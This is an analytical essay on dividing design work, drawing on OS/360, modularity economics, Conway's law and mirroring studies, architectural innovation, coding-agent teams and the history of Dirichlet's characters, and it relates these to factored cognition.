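When IBM was planning OS/360, Brooks had to choose who would write its specification. The architecture manager said his ten people could do it well in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The manager responsible for implementing the control program said his 150 people could do it on time, with the architects coordinating, and would otherwise sit idle for ten months. The architecture manager replied that the larger group would also finish three months late and would write a much worse specification.

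Brooks chose the larger group, and by his account the architecture manager was right on both counts. Assuming everyone worked on the specification full time, the large group spent 1,500 person-months on it, while the small group would have spent 100 and finished at the same time. Brooks also blamed the lack of conceptual integrity for making the system far more expensive to build and change, and estimated that it added a year to debugging. He later decided that the 150 programmers would have had plenty to do while the small group wrote the specification. With a rough idea of the functions and firm limits on memory and speed, they could have started on algorithms, tables and tools.

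This is one manager's recollection of one decision, and nobody knows what the ten architects would have produced. Brooks's book also suggests a different reason for the trouble. He warns that designers tend to overload their second system with ideas they left out of their first, and OS/360 was the second system for most of its designers. For example, it kept 26 bytes permanently in memory to handle 31 December correctly in leap years, which the computer's operator could have done by hand. The ten architects might have made the same mistake. Brooks cites IBM's earlier Stretch computer both as a success for separating architecture from implementation and as an example of an overloaded second system.

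Other faults in OS/360 are better evidence for his view. One program gave programmers an excellent way to run software too big for memory, by letting them plan in advance which parts would take turns in the same space. But the rest of OS/360 was designed to assign memory while programs were running, so Brooks thought the effort should have gone into making that faster. The scheduler managed a fixed queue of jobs very well, but its design made it hard to serve people at remote terminals. Someone examining either program by itself would have had good reason to approve it.

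### How many minds the hardware needed

More people shaped IBM's hardware specification than Brooks's phrase "one mind" suggests. The ideas came from about ten people, two of whom, Gerry Blaauw and Andris Padegs, wrote the manual. Every week the architects met for half a day with representatives of the hardware and software implementers and the market planners. Anyone could suggest a change, and the chief architect decided if the group could not agree. Once a year, a larger group met for about two weeks to work through some 200 remaining questions, and each morning everyone received a manual updated with the previous day's decisions.

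This fits the idea of a group with a shared memory better than the idea that one person had to keep everything in mind at once. Brooks noted that the weekly meetings worked partly because the same people came for months, so nobody had to bring them up to date. Short, isolated tasks cannot provide that continuity.

Brooks reserved the writing for one or two people, because every definition requires small decisions that are not worth a full debate. One was how each operation should set the condition code, a small record of its outcome that later instructions could check. Separate writers could each choose a sensible convention and still leave programmers with several to remember. A written rule could prevent this if somebody knew in advance which decisions would come up. Otherwise, the easiest way to keep the decisions consistent is for the same person to make them.

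IBM was also able to enforce the manual because it was building several models of System/360 at once and needed them all to be compatible. This gave the architects as much political weight as the implementers. On most computer projects, people change the manual when it disagrees with the machine. When engineers made System/360 imitate an older computer, the IBM 1401, the existing machine served as the specification. They found 30 side effects of supposedly invalid operations that programmers had come to rely on. Nobody had chosen these as part of the interface, but the new machines had to reproduce them.

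A manual may not be enough for one group to take over a whole design from another. In a later essay, *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) recalls perhaps half a dozen occasions when a company moved an unfinished project to a different laboratory. The new team had good documentation, some advanced designs and some of the original people, but every time it effectively started again. Brooks blamed the break-up of the old team. About six remembered cases do not settle the cause, but they are evidence against assuming that new workers can take over an unfinished design from its written record.

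### What Brooks conceded to Parnas

On OS/360, every programmer received a copy of the project workbook, which eventually ran to more than 10,000 pages. Brooks wanted everybody to see everything, and in 1975 he called Parnas's information hiding a "recipe for disaster". Twenty years later he wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". He had come to think that hiding details makes a system easier to change and lets programmers build with large, tested pieces instead of single statements. He still saw a risk that programmers who can't look behind an interface will misunderstand its exact specification.

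He still believed in conceptual integrity, and lecture slides by Anderson (2000), *20th Anniversary Reflections*, quote him as "more convinced than ever" of it. The two ideas are compatible, since the architects can agree on everything that users see without all the programmers reading one another's code. But in the 1995 essay he also praises companies for handing power to small teams, such as Microsoft, where teams of 30 to 40 people controlled their own features, schedules and working methods. If each team also chooses how its features look to users, someone still has to make sure that the features fit together.

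### The value of choosing each part separately

Baldwin and Henkel (2014) cite System/360 as the first "truly modular" computer, because customers could add disk drives, tape drives and printers to an existing system as modules. According to The Innovation Show, a podcast that interviewed Baldwin and Clark, a small group of IBM staff shut away in a Connecticut motel produced the design rules. Other companies soon made devices that plugged into IBM's machines without asking permission. Baldwin and Clark report in *Design Rules* (2000) that more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry by 1980, and that 80 per cent of them made modules rather than whole systems. This is one industry, and other things changed in those years too, but the case shows that people who had no part in making the rules could design parts that worked.

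Baldwin and Clark explain the advantage in terms of options, as in the earlier example where designers could replace two modules separately or only together. Their general version uses a bell curve. Let X be how much better a new design turns out to be than the old one, and suppose that X has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Designers keep the new design if X is positive and the old one if it is not. Their average gain is therefore

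∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

(The integral is easy because x · e^(−x²/2σ²) is the derivative of −σ² · e^(−x²/2σ²).)

Now suppose the design consists of j independent modules of equal variance. The variances of independent quantities add up, so each module has variance σ²/j and standard deviation σ/√j. The right to keep or reject one new module is worth 0.4σ/√j, and all j rights together are worth

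j × 0.4σ/√j = 0.4σ√j.

With 25 modules, the rights to keep or reject each one separately are together worth five times as much as the right to keep or reject the undivided design. If the whole design has a standard deviation σ of 100, the right to keep or reject it is worth about 40. Each of the 25 modules then has a standard deviation of 20, so the right to keep or reject one module is worth about 8, and all 25 rights are worth about 200.

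Designers can also try more than once. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) bases its analysis on the average value of the best of several parallel attempts. If designers can choose between the old version and two new ones, the choice is worth about 0.68σ. Continuing with σ = 100, suppose each complete round of redesign costs 30. For the undivided design, a second attempt adds only 28, less than it costs, so designers stop after one and gain about 10 after costs. With 25 modules, the second round adds 141. Two rounds are worth about 341 and cost 60, for a gain of about 281. So the advantage can be much more than fivefold once modularity makes extra attempts worthwhile. In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark put the advantage at 25 times or more.

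### What the formula takes for granted

Design rules also cost something to make, and *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* subtracts the cost of creating the modular architecture from the total value of the options. With one attempt and σ = 100, splitting the design into 25 modules raises the value from 40 to 200, so the split is worthwhile if the rules cost less than 160. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, note that in Baldwin and Clark's model this cost rises with the complexity of the design. Without that cost, splitting further would always increase the value in the formula; 100 modules, for example, are worth twice as much as 25.

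The modules also have to succeed or fail independently. Suppose they all use a new kind of chip that turns out to be slow. If every pair of modules has correlation ρ, and the variance of the whole stays the same, the multiplier changes from √j to

√(j / (1 + (j − 1)ρ)).

With a correlation of only 0.2, 25 modules are worth about 2.1 times as much as the undivided design, and no number of modules can raise this above 2.24. If the correlation is 1, there is no gain. Rodrigues and Armada reach the same conclusion for perfectly correlated modules with identical risk, unless the modules are also cheaper or more valuable. A mistake in the design rules could cause such a correlation, because it would affect every module that follows them.

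Baldwin and Clark also assume that dividing a design does not change its overall odds of success. Rodrigues and Armada point out that division may lower those odds if the designers don't know enough about how the parts depend on one another. The options that division creates can make up for some loss, so designers don't need to understand everything before they divide the design.

Like Simon's arithmetic about the watchmakers, the formula puts a value on a good division but doesn't show how to find one, or whether 150 people could share the work of finding it. At IBM, a few people wrote the rules and the hundreds of firms came later. This is consistent with Brooks's view that the rules needed a small group, but the firms would also have come later if a large group had written the rules.

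### Too many modules

In a passage that Avigad quotes, *Design Rules* says that modularity reduces "cycling", where a change in one place forces people to redo work in another. Dividing a system in the wrong places can increase cycling. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated what happens when designers guess the wrong number of modules.

In their main experiment, a design consisted of 30 yes-or-no decisions. These really belonged to five groups of six, with many connections inside each group and a few between groups. Each decision contributed a random amount between 0 and 1, which could change whenever that decision or one it depended on changed. Overall performance was the average of the 30 contributions.

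The simulated designers did not know about the five groups. They divided the decisions into modules of equal size, from a single module of 30 decisions to 30 modules of one decision each. In every period, each module's team considered reversing one random decision in its module, and did so if this would improve that module. The teams acted at the same time and ignored the effect on other modules.

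Averaged over 100 runs, designs with the correct five modules reached a performance of 0.680 after 100 periods, while the undivided design reached 0.663. The undivided design improved more slowly because it could try only one change per period instead of five, but it reached 0.685 after 1,000 periods. With 30 modules, performance stopped improving after about ten periods and fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Getting the number of modules slightly wrong did little harm, since designs with three or six modules were not significantly worse than those with five.

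A design can get stuck like this even in a simpler case. Suppose two engineers are designing parts that work only if their plugs match, and each engineer chooses between two kinds of plug. They start with different plugs. Both switch at the same time to match each other, so the plugs still don't match, and in the next period both switch back. An engineer in charge of both parts would change only one plug, and the plugs would then match.

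The result changed when ten firms could copy one another's better modules but made no changes of their own. Too many modules then did less harm than too few, because copying a large module replaces good decisions along with bad ones. When firms both copied modules and made their own changes, too many modules again did more harm. The correct design reached 0.718, while designs with 15 or 30 modules improved only slightly on their starting level. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure should prefer too few modules to too many.

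They compare this with a newspaper account of Intel's Itanium chip, on which as many as 500 people worked. Separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the team first put them together in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. A new manufacturing process solved that problem. Engineers then began making small changes to speed up slow signals, but many of these changes disrupted the timing of other modules, so a change to one module could affect several hundred people.

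But the simulation contains no design rules. A rule that everyone must use the same kind of plug would have solved the engineers' problem, no matter how many engineers there were. So the results show that cutting through connections nobody has dealt with is harmful, but they don't show that small modules are harmful when their interfaces are good. The simulation also understates the difficulty of large modules, because nobody in it gets confused by 30 connected decisions.

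For factored cognition, this is a reason to worry about short tasks. If workers have only fifteen minutes, they need small modules, whether or not the problem divides that finely. Whoever combines the answers can reject a change that makes the whole worse, which nobody could do in the simplest simulation. But that may only stop the cycling, and to make progress someone still has to see which decisions belong together.

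### Linux and the bazaar

The best-known case against central design is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991 and that several thousand developers around the world worked on, mostly in their spare time. Torvalds released new versions early and often and delegated as much as he could. The result seemed to the programmer Eric Raymond like "a great babbling bazaar", but the system was stable and kept getting better. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) recalls that when he came across Linux, after ten years of work on Unix and open-source software, he believed that software above a certain complexity needed central planning. One expert or a small group would build it in isolation, like a cathedral, and release it when it was ready.

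This was surprising because Brooks had also argued that complexity and bugs grow with the square of the number of programmers, while the amount of work should grow only in proportion to it, as Raymond explains in *Beyond Brooks's Law*. Ten programmers form 45 pairs who may need to coordinate, while 1,000 form 499,500. A project with thousands of contributors should therefore be an unstable mess. Raymond watched the Linux community for three years to find out why Linux wasn't, and then spent a year testing his explanation on a project of his own.

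Much of his explanation concerns finding mistakes. He argues that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", because somebody will notice each problem and somebody will see how to fix it. This work divides well because a user can discover that a program crashes without knowing what other users are doing. But a lack of conceptual integrity doesn't cause a crash. Each strange feature may work perfectly, as the memory-planning program in OS/360 did.

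Raymond's own test is not strong evidence about large systems either. He used fetchmail, a program for collecting email. Lecture notes from Loyola University Chicago, also called *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, describe it as a relatively simple utility. Raymond alone led the project, and he had already decided what he wanted to prove.

Raymond concedes that it would be very hard to start a project's design from nothing as a bazaar, and that neither he nor Torvalds tried. Volunteers need a running program to test and improve. He also thinks that a coordinator doesn't need brilliant ideas but must be able to recognise other people's good ones. Linux also followed the design of Unix, which a small group at Bell Labs had begun in 1969, so Linux's contributors already agreed about much of what an operating system should look like to its users.

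Baldwin and Clark (2006) reply differently in *The Architecture of Participation*, arguing that volunteers join projects that are already modular. In their theoretical model, modular code gives developers more reason to join a project and stay with it. For example, if two developers both need the same two modules, they can write one each and exchange them. If the program were indivisible, each might wait for the other to write it. On this account, Linux needed an architecture as much as System/360 did, though researchers have had to measure real programs to find out how modular volunteers' code is.

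Raymond still has an important point despite these replies. Brooks accepted that good ideas often come from implementers and users, but he wanted a few architects to control the specification. In Linux, thousands of people could propose changes directly to the program, and it did not fall apart as it grew. But these contributors could read all the code, follow arguments about earlier changes and spend months learning how the system worked before suggesting changes.

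## Programs built by firms and by volunteers: whether a system copies the group that made it

The programmer Melvin Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that an organisation can only produce designs that copy its own lines of communication. If he is right, programs built by volunteers should have a different structure from those built by firms. Most of the volunteers who wrote Linux never met, while a commercial operating system usually comes from one firm's engineers, who can talk in person.

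### Conway's law

If two parts of a system have to work together, the people who designed them must have agreed on an interface, so they must have communicated. If the parts never interact, their designers had nothing to agree on. The system can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that interact. The design groups can be drawn the same way, with a line between any two groups that communicated. If each group designed one part, the two diagrams are identical. If one group designed several parts, the dots for those parts merge into one in the diagram of groups.

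Conway gives the example of eight people at a research organisation who had to write compilers for two programming languages. Five of them worked on COBOL and three on ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his article because it did not prove its thesis. A computer magazine published it, and Brooks named the claim "Conway's law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*. The reviewers had a point, since Conway concedes in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiating an interface. For example, firms that made disk drives for System/360 could follow IBM's design rules without talking to the architects, and it isn't clear whether that counts as negotiating.

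Conway's point about timing is harder to dismiss. A manager needs a preliminary idea of the parts before assigning work. Each assignment then rules out designs that would require close cooperation between people who no longer talk to each other. Conway concludes that no design group can be "both organized and unbiased". He applies this to theories as well as machines. For example, if investigators of a plane crash assign one team to study the damage and another to study the radio messages, both teams may miss that a broken antenna stopped the messages.

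### Five pairs of programs

Researchers call the modern version of Conway's claim the mirroring hypothesis. It predicts that people whose tasks depend on each other will have ties, such as talking regularly, sharing an office or working for the same firm, and that people whose tasks are independent will have few. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested one consequence of the hypothesis, that scattered volunteers should write more modular programs than a close-knit team writing the same kind of program.

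Suitable pairs were hard to find. Many open-source projects have only one or two developers, so MacCormack and colleagues considered only widely used programs with at least 300 source files. Firms rarely let outsiders see their code, so for some pairs the researchers used the first public release of a program that a firm had developed privately, or a program by a small, dedicated team. They matched programs by function and, where they could, by size. For example, they compared GnuCash, a personal finance program that had 138 contributors in 27 countries, with MyBooks, which a "handful" of programmers wrote at one location.

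They measured each program's propagation cost, the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect. If code in file A calls a function in file B, a change to B may require a change to A. If B in turn calls C, a change to C may affect A too. Their example has six files:

| File | Calls | Depends on, directly or indirectly (including itself) |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | A, B, C, D, E, F |
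| B | D | B, D |
| C | E | C, E, F |
| D | none | D |
| E | F | E, F |
| F | none | F |

The last column has 15 entries out of a possible 36, so the propagation cost is 15/36, or about 42 per cent. It depends on how the calls are arranged as well as how many there are. With the same number of calls, five, it would be 31 per cent if A called every other file directly and 58 per cent if the files formed a single chain from A to F.

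The real programs differed a great deal:

| Type of program | Open-source community | Firm or small team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (a version closer in size to XNU), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
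| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every comparison. A change to one file in Solaris could affect more than 2,400 others on average. StarCalc has more than twice the propagation cost of Gnumeric despite a slightly lower density of direct dependencies, so the difference isn't simply that the firms' programs contain more calls.

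Gnumeric's propagation cost is also much higher than those of the other open-source programs. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40 per cent of the changes to it, and four people about 70 per cent. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost is below 1 per cent, the most active person had made less than 7 per cent. So a small group did most of the work on Gnumeric, which fits the hypothesis. But the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing Gnumeric's high figure, and they mention another, that spreadsheets may need more connections. StarCalc, also a spreadsheet, has the highest figure among the firms' programs, which fits the second explanation just as well.

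The study covers only five pairs, and the researchers chose only open-source projects that had succeeded. Some of these projects started after their commercial counterparts, and their developers may have learned from the earlier programs. The researchers also compared whole organisations and didn't check whether the people who wrote two connected files had ever talked to each other.

### Where mirroring fails

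Other researchers have checked individual connections. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies that observed both the technical dependencies in a project and the ties between the people working on it. Of these, 68 asked whether the two matched:

| | Matched | Partly matched | Did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (50 studies) | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
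| Open collaborations (18 studies) | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

The result for open collaborations seems to contradict the paired comparison, but four of the five studies that supported mirroring in them did so because the code was modular and fairly easy to understand. Studies that looked at who worked on which part often found the same developers working all over the program, or people with no lasting ties working closely together for a short time. On FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module on the same day. In some programming contests, entrants could copy and change one another's code, and the winning entry combined the work of dozens of competitors.

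Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to tools that let everyone see the current program, change it and quickly test the result. People can then coordinate through the program itself, by reading the code to learn what others have done and restoring an earlier version if a change does harm. This works best for small contributions that people can make without knowing what others are about to do. On parts of the program that depend heavily on each other, a core group of developers still talks frequently.

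So loosely connected people can produce tightly connected designs, but they do it by looking at the whole program, which workers in Ought's trees can't do.

Firms also benefited when people knew about more than their own tasks. In 20 of the 64 studies of firms' performance, engineers or managers had deliberately learned about technology outside their own part of the work, and all of these firms did well. Colfer and Baldwin warn that management researchers tend to study successful firms, so they may have missed failures. In ten other studies, firms did badly because they had divided the work before they understood how the parts depended on one another. For example, Chrysler gave a supplier written interface specifications for a Jeep's windscreen wipers, but the supplier misunderstood some of them and the design failed. The two companies started again, this time with face-to-face meetings and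 daily phone calls.

### Which way causation runs

Conway thought that an organisation's communication shapes its designs. The sociologist James Thompson had independently argued in 1967 that the design shapes the organisation's communication, because managers should group people whose tasks depend on each other. A match between communication and design is consistent with both views, so it doesn't show who is right.

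MacCormack and colleagues suggest several explanations for their results. Engineers in one office can easily use what they know about a colleague's module to make the program faster, and each time they do, they add a connection. Alternatively, the founders of an open-source project may make it modular on purpose, because volunteers won't join a project they can't understand. Or founders may start projects of every kind, and volunteers may join only the modular ones. In that case, the volunteers' lack of contact would explain which projects survive, but not how they were originally designed. This is close to Baldwin and Clark's argument about Linux.

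People can also overcome their organisation's habits. Colfer and Baldwin describe four close-knit teams inside firms that deliberately created modular designs, including the team that reorganised the Mozilla browser after volunteers found its code too complex. Conway's law is therefore a tendency that people can resist if they know about it and have time.

Gosme (2025), in *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems*, suggests that the direction of influence between developers and code changes as a project matures. He tracked code survival and developer activity in 50 open-source projects. Early in a project, activity predicted later survival better than survival predicted later activity. In mature projects, the two predicted each other almost equally well. Developers may therefore shape the code at first and later have to work within it. But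 the result weakens or reverses with some other cutoffs between early and mature. Code survival is also not a measure of modularity, and prediction does not establish causation.

### Old parts with new connections

If a group's communication follows the existing design, the group should have particular trouble when the right design changes. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied changes that alter how a product's parts fit together but keep the basic idea behind each part. Their example is a firm that makes large ceiling fans and wants to make a portable one. The new fan still has a motor, a blade and controls, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and a lighter housing may react differently to the blade's movement.

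Henderson and Clark argue that a firm's knowledge of how a product's parts affect each other is mostly in its habits. At a firm that makes fans, the motor and blade designers meet every week because those parts affect each other. The people who design the controls ask about the motor's power and ignore what it is made of. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at the motor and housing, because that worked last time. These habits save time while the design is stable, and engineers can follow them without being able to explain them. One carmaker's engineers had a usual way of designing bonnets that had always worked with ordinary steel, although no one knew quite why. When they used it with a thinner, stronger steel, the bonnet vibrated with the engine.

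Their main evidence comes from the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used to make computer chips. An aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. In early "contact" aligners, the mask touched the wafer during exposure, which could damage the mask. "Proximity" aligners leave a small gap between the mask and the wafer.

In 1973, Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, and it was the first to offer one that could also work as a proximity aligner, with a gap between the mask and the wafer. Its designers slightly modified the mechanism that separated the two. In a contact aligner, this mechanism matters only while the operator lines up the pattern, because the mask and wafer are pressed together afterwards. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold them exactly parallel, at exactly the right distance,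 throughout the exposure. How well it does this depends on how it connects to the rest of the machine as well as on its own design.

The gap mechanism in Kasper's proximity aligner wasn't accurate enough. When customers complained, the firm blamed errors in their wafer processing, which had been the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon introduced a much better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper examined it and concluded that it was "merely a copy" of their own. They missed the redesigned gap mechanism because they judged the machine by the standards for contact aligners. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

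Something similar happened three more times. Perkin-Elmer took the lead with machines that projected the mask's image onto the wafer, then lost it to GCA's "steppers", which exposed the wafer one area at a time. Perkin-Elmer's engineers had correctly forecast how each component of a stepper would improve, but not how much the improvements would help one another. GCA then lost the lead to Nikon, whose advance lay partly in how the optical system fitted into the rest of the machine. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and few people there were responsible for understanding how the components fitted together.

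Henderson and Clark interviewed over a hundred people and checked their account with participants. But they chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that other things also went wrong, including rapid changes of management at Kasper. Their study is better evidence of how an old division of labour can hide a new connection than of how often this happens.

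Kasper's engineers were skilled, and by 1973 their contact aligners could print patterns a third the size of those they had started with. Their division of labour had also been right for the earlier machine. A group that divides up a new problem before finding the right concepts lacks even that advantage. Each member may answer their own question correctly, while nobody has the job of asking about a connection that the division left out.

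A tree of workers is easier to reorganise than a firm like Kasper. Conway recommended flexible organisations because the first design is almost never the best. Reorganising a firm is slow and unpopular, while a worker in a tree can discard one set of subquestions and write another. But the worker first has to notice that the division is wrong, which the team at Kasper failed to do even with Canon's better machine in front of them.

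### Teams of AI agents

People now often give programming tasks to teams of AI agents. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that modularity and human divisions of labour exist largely because people can keep so little in mind at once, and that developers should not impose them on AI agents. If that is right, evidence from firms may not apply to teams of agents.

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and nearly every use of a shared file in 1,902 runs of two coding tasks, most of them by teams of agents using the same Claude model. In one task, each agent knew part of a specification that the team had to put together. In the other, each agent wrote one or more steps of a calculation, and the team had to agree on how the steps would connect. Nearly all the agents on teams with the divided specification messaged one another. Teams with the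 chain of steps formed sparse networks, and in those with 16 agents, each exchanged direct messages with an average of only 0.28 of the other 15.

Here the task shaped the communication, as Thompson would have expected. Telling one agent it was the coordinator did not make it the centre of the network or reliably improve the results. The experiment doesn't test Conway's claim, which would require giving differently organised teams the same task and comparing the structure of their code.

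One failure does resemble what happened in firms. In ten teams, eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation. All ten teams failed because the agents couldn't agree whether to round after every step or only at the end. For example, if a price of $1.36 has a 10 per cent discount and then 20 per cent tax, the total is $1.47 with rounding at the end and $1.46 with rounding after each step. Either rule makes sense within a single step, but no agent was responsible for choosing one for the whole calculation.

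*The Specification Gap* (2026), another study of coding agents, takes from Conway's law the idea that the specification agents share is their line of communication. One sentence about rounding in such a specification would probably have prevented the failure. Unlike Kasper's engineers, the agents had noticed the problem. They discussed rounding in every run but still needed someone to make the decision.

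## Dirichlet's theorem and the Mozilla browser: finding the right structure by repeated revision

The agents that disagreed about rounding had only one attempt at their program. People who work on a proof or a program for years can start with an awkward structure and improve it as they learn what they need. If small improvements add up to a good concept, nobody has to find it all at once, and many people can share the work.

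Dirichlet's theorem is a good test of this idea. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved that the sequence m, m + k, m + 2k, … contains infinitely many primes whenever m and k have no common factor. For example, infinitely many primes end in 7. Textbooks now prove this with functions called characters. Avigad and Morris's *The concept of "character" in Dirichlet's theorem on primes* (2012) traces these functions through ninety years of later versions of the proof. In *Mathematics and language* (2015), Avigad recalls that he and Morris were surprised to find no notion of a character in Dirichlet's own papers.

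### What a character does

Dirichlet built on Euler's proof that there are infinitely many primes. For any s greater than 1,

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = the product, over all primes q, of 1/(1 − 1/qˢ).

Each factor on the right equals 1 + 1/qˢ + 1/q²ˢ + …. Multiplying these sums together gives each 1/nˢ exactly once, because every whole number is a product of primes in only one way. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into the sum of 1/qˢ over all primes, plus an amount that stays bounded. As s approaches 1, the left-hand side grows without limit, so the sum over the primes must too, which would be impossible if there were only finitely many primes.

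Suppose we want only the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. We could multiply each term 1/nˢ by f(n), which is 1 if n leaves remainder 1 and 0 otherwise. But Euler's product requires f(uv) = f(u)f(v), and this fails for u = v = 3, since f(9) = 1 and f(3) = 0. The way out is to build f from functions that do have this property. Modulo 4 there are two of them, and they are the characters:

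- χ₀(n) is 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even.
- χ₁(n) is 1 if n leaves remainder 1, −1 if it leaves remainder 3, and 0 if n is even.

Half of χ₀ + χ₁ is f, and half of χ₀ − χ₁ picks out remainder 3 in the same way.

With χ₀, Euler's argument shows that the sum of 1/qˢ over the odd primes grows without limit as s approaches 1. With χ₁, the series on the left becomes 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which approaches π/4. Its logarithm stays bounded, and therefore so does

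−1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ − 1/11ˢ + 1/13ˢ + …,

where each prime has the sign that χ₁ gives it. Adding this to the sum over the odd primes gives twice the sum over primes with remainder 1. Subtracting it gives twice the sum over primes with remainder 3. Both results grow without limit, so there are infinitely many primes of each kind.

For a general modulus k, a character is a function χ from the whole numbers to the complex numbers such that χ(uv) = χ(u)χ(v). The value χ(n) depends only on the remainder of n modulo k, and is zero exactly when n and k share a factor greater than 1. L(s, χ) is the sum of χ(n)/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. The hardest part of the general proof is showing that none of these sums approaches zero as s approaches 1. If one did, its logarithm would be unbounded.

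### How Dirichlet managed without characters

Dirichlet worked with formulas for the values of characters. Modulo 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ leave the remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3, so every n that is not a multiple of 5 has the same remainder as 2ᵞ for some exponent γ from 0 to 3. Let ω be one of the four numbers whose fourth power is 1, namely 1, i, −1 and −i. Where a modern author writes χ(n), Dirichlet wrote ωᵞ:

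| ω | n ≡ 1 (γ = 0) | n ≡ 2 (γ = 1) | n ≡ 3 (γ = 3) | n ≡ 4 (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i | 1 | i | −i | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −i | 1 | −i | i | −1 |

Each row is a character. The column for remainder 1 adds up to 4 and the other columns add up to 0, so adding the four rows picks out remainder 1. To pick out remainder 2 instead, we multiply each row by the complex conjugate of its entry in the remainder 2 column before adding. Taking the conjugate swaps i and −i.

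Dirichlet derived facts like these during the proof, by adding up powers of ω. The reader had to remember that γ depends on n, although the notation does not show it. The labels also depend on using powers of 2. With powers of 3, the rows for i and −i swap, but the four characters stay the same.

Larger moduli require much more bookkeeping. For 120, which is 8 × 3 × 5, each value is a product θᵅφᵝωᵞω′ᵞ′ of four roots with four exponents, and there are 32 ways to choose the roots. A modern author sums over the 32 characters, while Dirichlet summed over combinations of four numbers that described those characters. He also treated his version of Euler's product as a formula containing many separate equations, where a modern author would state one equation about χ.

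### Ninety years of revision

Dirichlet made the first improvement himself. In 1841 he extended the theorem to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers, which made the formulas even longer. This time he named the whole expression Ωₙ and listed four "important properties". Two are that Ωₙ respects multiplication and depends only on the remainder of n. The other two give the sum of a row or a column of a table like the one above. Once he had proved these properties, he could use them without returning to the roots and exponents.

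Richard Dedekind published Dirichlet's lectures in 1863, with an appendix on the theorem. He pointed out that Euler's product works for any function with ψ(n)ψ(n′) = ψ(nn′), so readers could follow that part without knowing about roots of unity. But he used the notation χ(n) only in a footnote, and he still described his sums as running over systems of roots.

The general concept of a character came partly from a different problem. Carl Friedrich Gauss had used the word "character" for certain values of 1 or −1 that help classify expressions such as ax² + 2bxy + cy². In 1879 Dedekind explained Gauss's classification using groups of ideals, and called the corresponding functions on these groups characters. Heinrich Weber extended the definition to every finite commutative group in 1882. He constructed the characters from roots of unity, but also proved that any function that preserves multiplication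 must be one of them. Later authors could therefore define characters by that property, without the construction.

They took a long time to do so. Dedekind himself never rewrote the 1863 appendix, although he published new editions of the book in 1879 and 1894. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard numbered the characters and added them up by number. That removed the roots and exponents from the main sums, but the proof also uses each character's conjugate, and one cannot tell the conjugate's number from the character's own. In 1897 Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin studied characters as objects with their own properties, sorted them by their values, and wrote his version of L(s, χ) with the character in the notation.

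Leopold Kronecker, a former student of Dirichlet's, wanted more explicit information than Dirichlet had given. In lectures that his student Kurt Hensel published in 1901, he showed how to calculate, for any number, a larger one such that a prime of the required kind lies between them. He kept the explicit construction of the characters but represented each list of exponents by one label, (k), so that readers could ignore the list when they did not need it. The conjugate of character (k) was (−k).

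In his 1909 textbook, Edmund Landau constructed the characters and then proved four short theorems about them, essentially the properties that Dirichlet had listed in 1841. He then told readers they could "quickly forget the rather complicated definition" of the characters. Later in the book he changed his notation from numbered series to L(s, χ), calling it more convenient. Avigad and Morris suggest he did this because he was about to relate characters to simpler ones with a smaller modulus, and with the old notation he would have needed another set of numbers to keep track of them. By 1927 he was defining characters by their properties and adding them up directly, much as textbooks do now.

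Ninety years is a poor measure of how hard the concept was to find, because mathematicians were also still working out what a group or a function was. For most of the nineteenth century they used "function" almost only for functions of real or complex numbers, and it was not obvious that a function could take another function as an argument, as L(s, χ) does. Dirichlet in 1841 and de la Vallée Poussin after him used a special symbol, S, for sums over characters. Avigad and Morris think this may have been a precaution against carrying over rules for ordinary sums that did not apply. Mathematicians also had good reason to stay close to notation their readers knew.

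### Whether the revisions could have been short tasks

This history is good evidence that a concept doesn't have to come from one person. At least five people contributed to this one, and none of them planned the result. Some of the steps look small, such as naming an expression or putting χ inside the brackets of L(s, χ).

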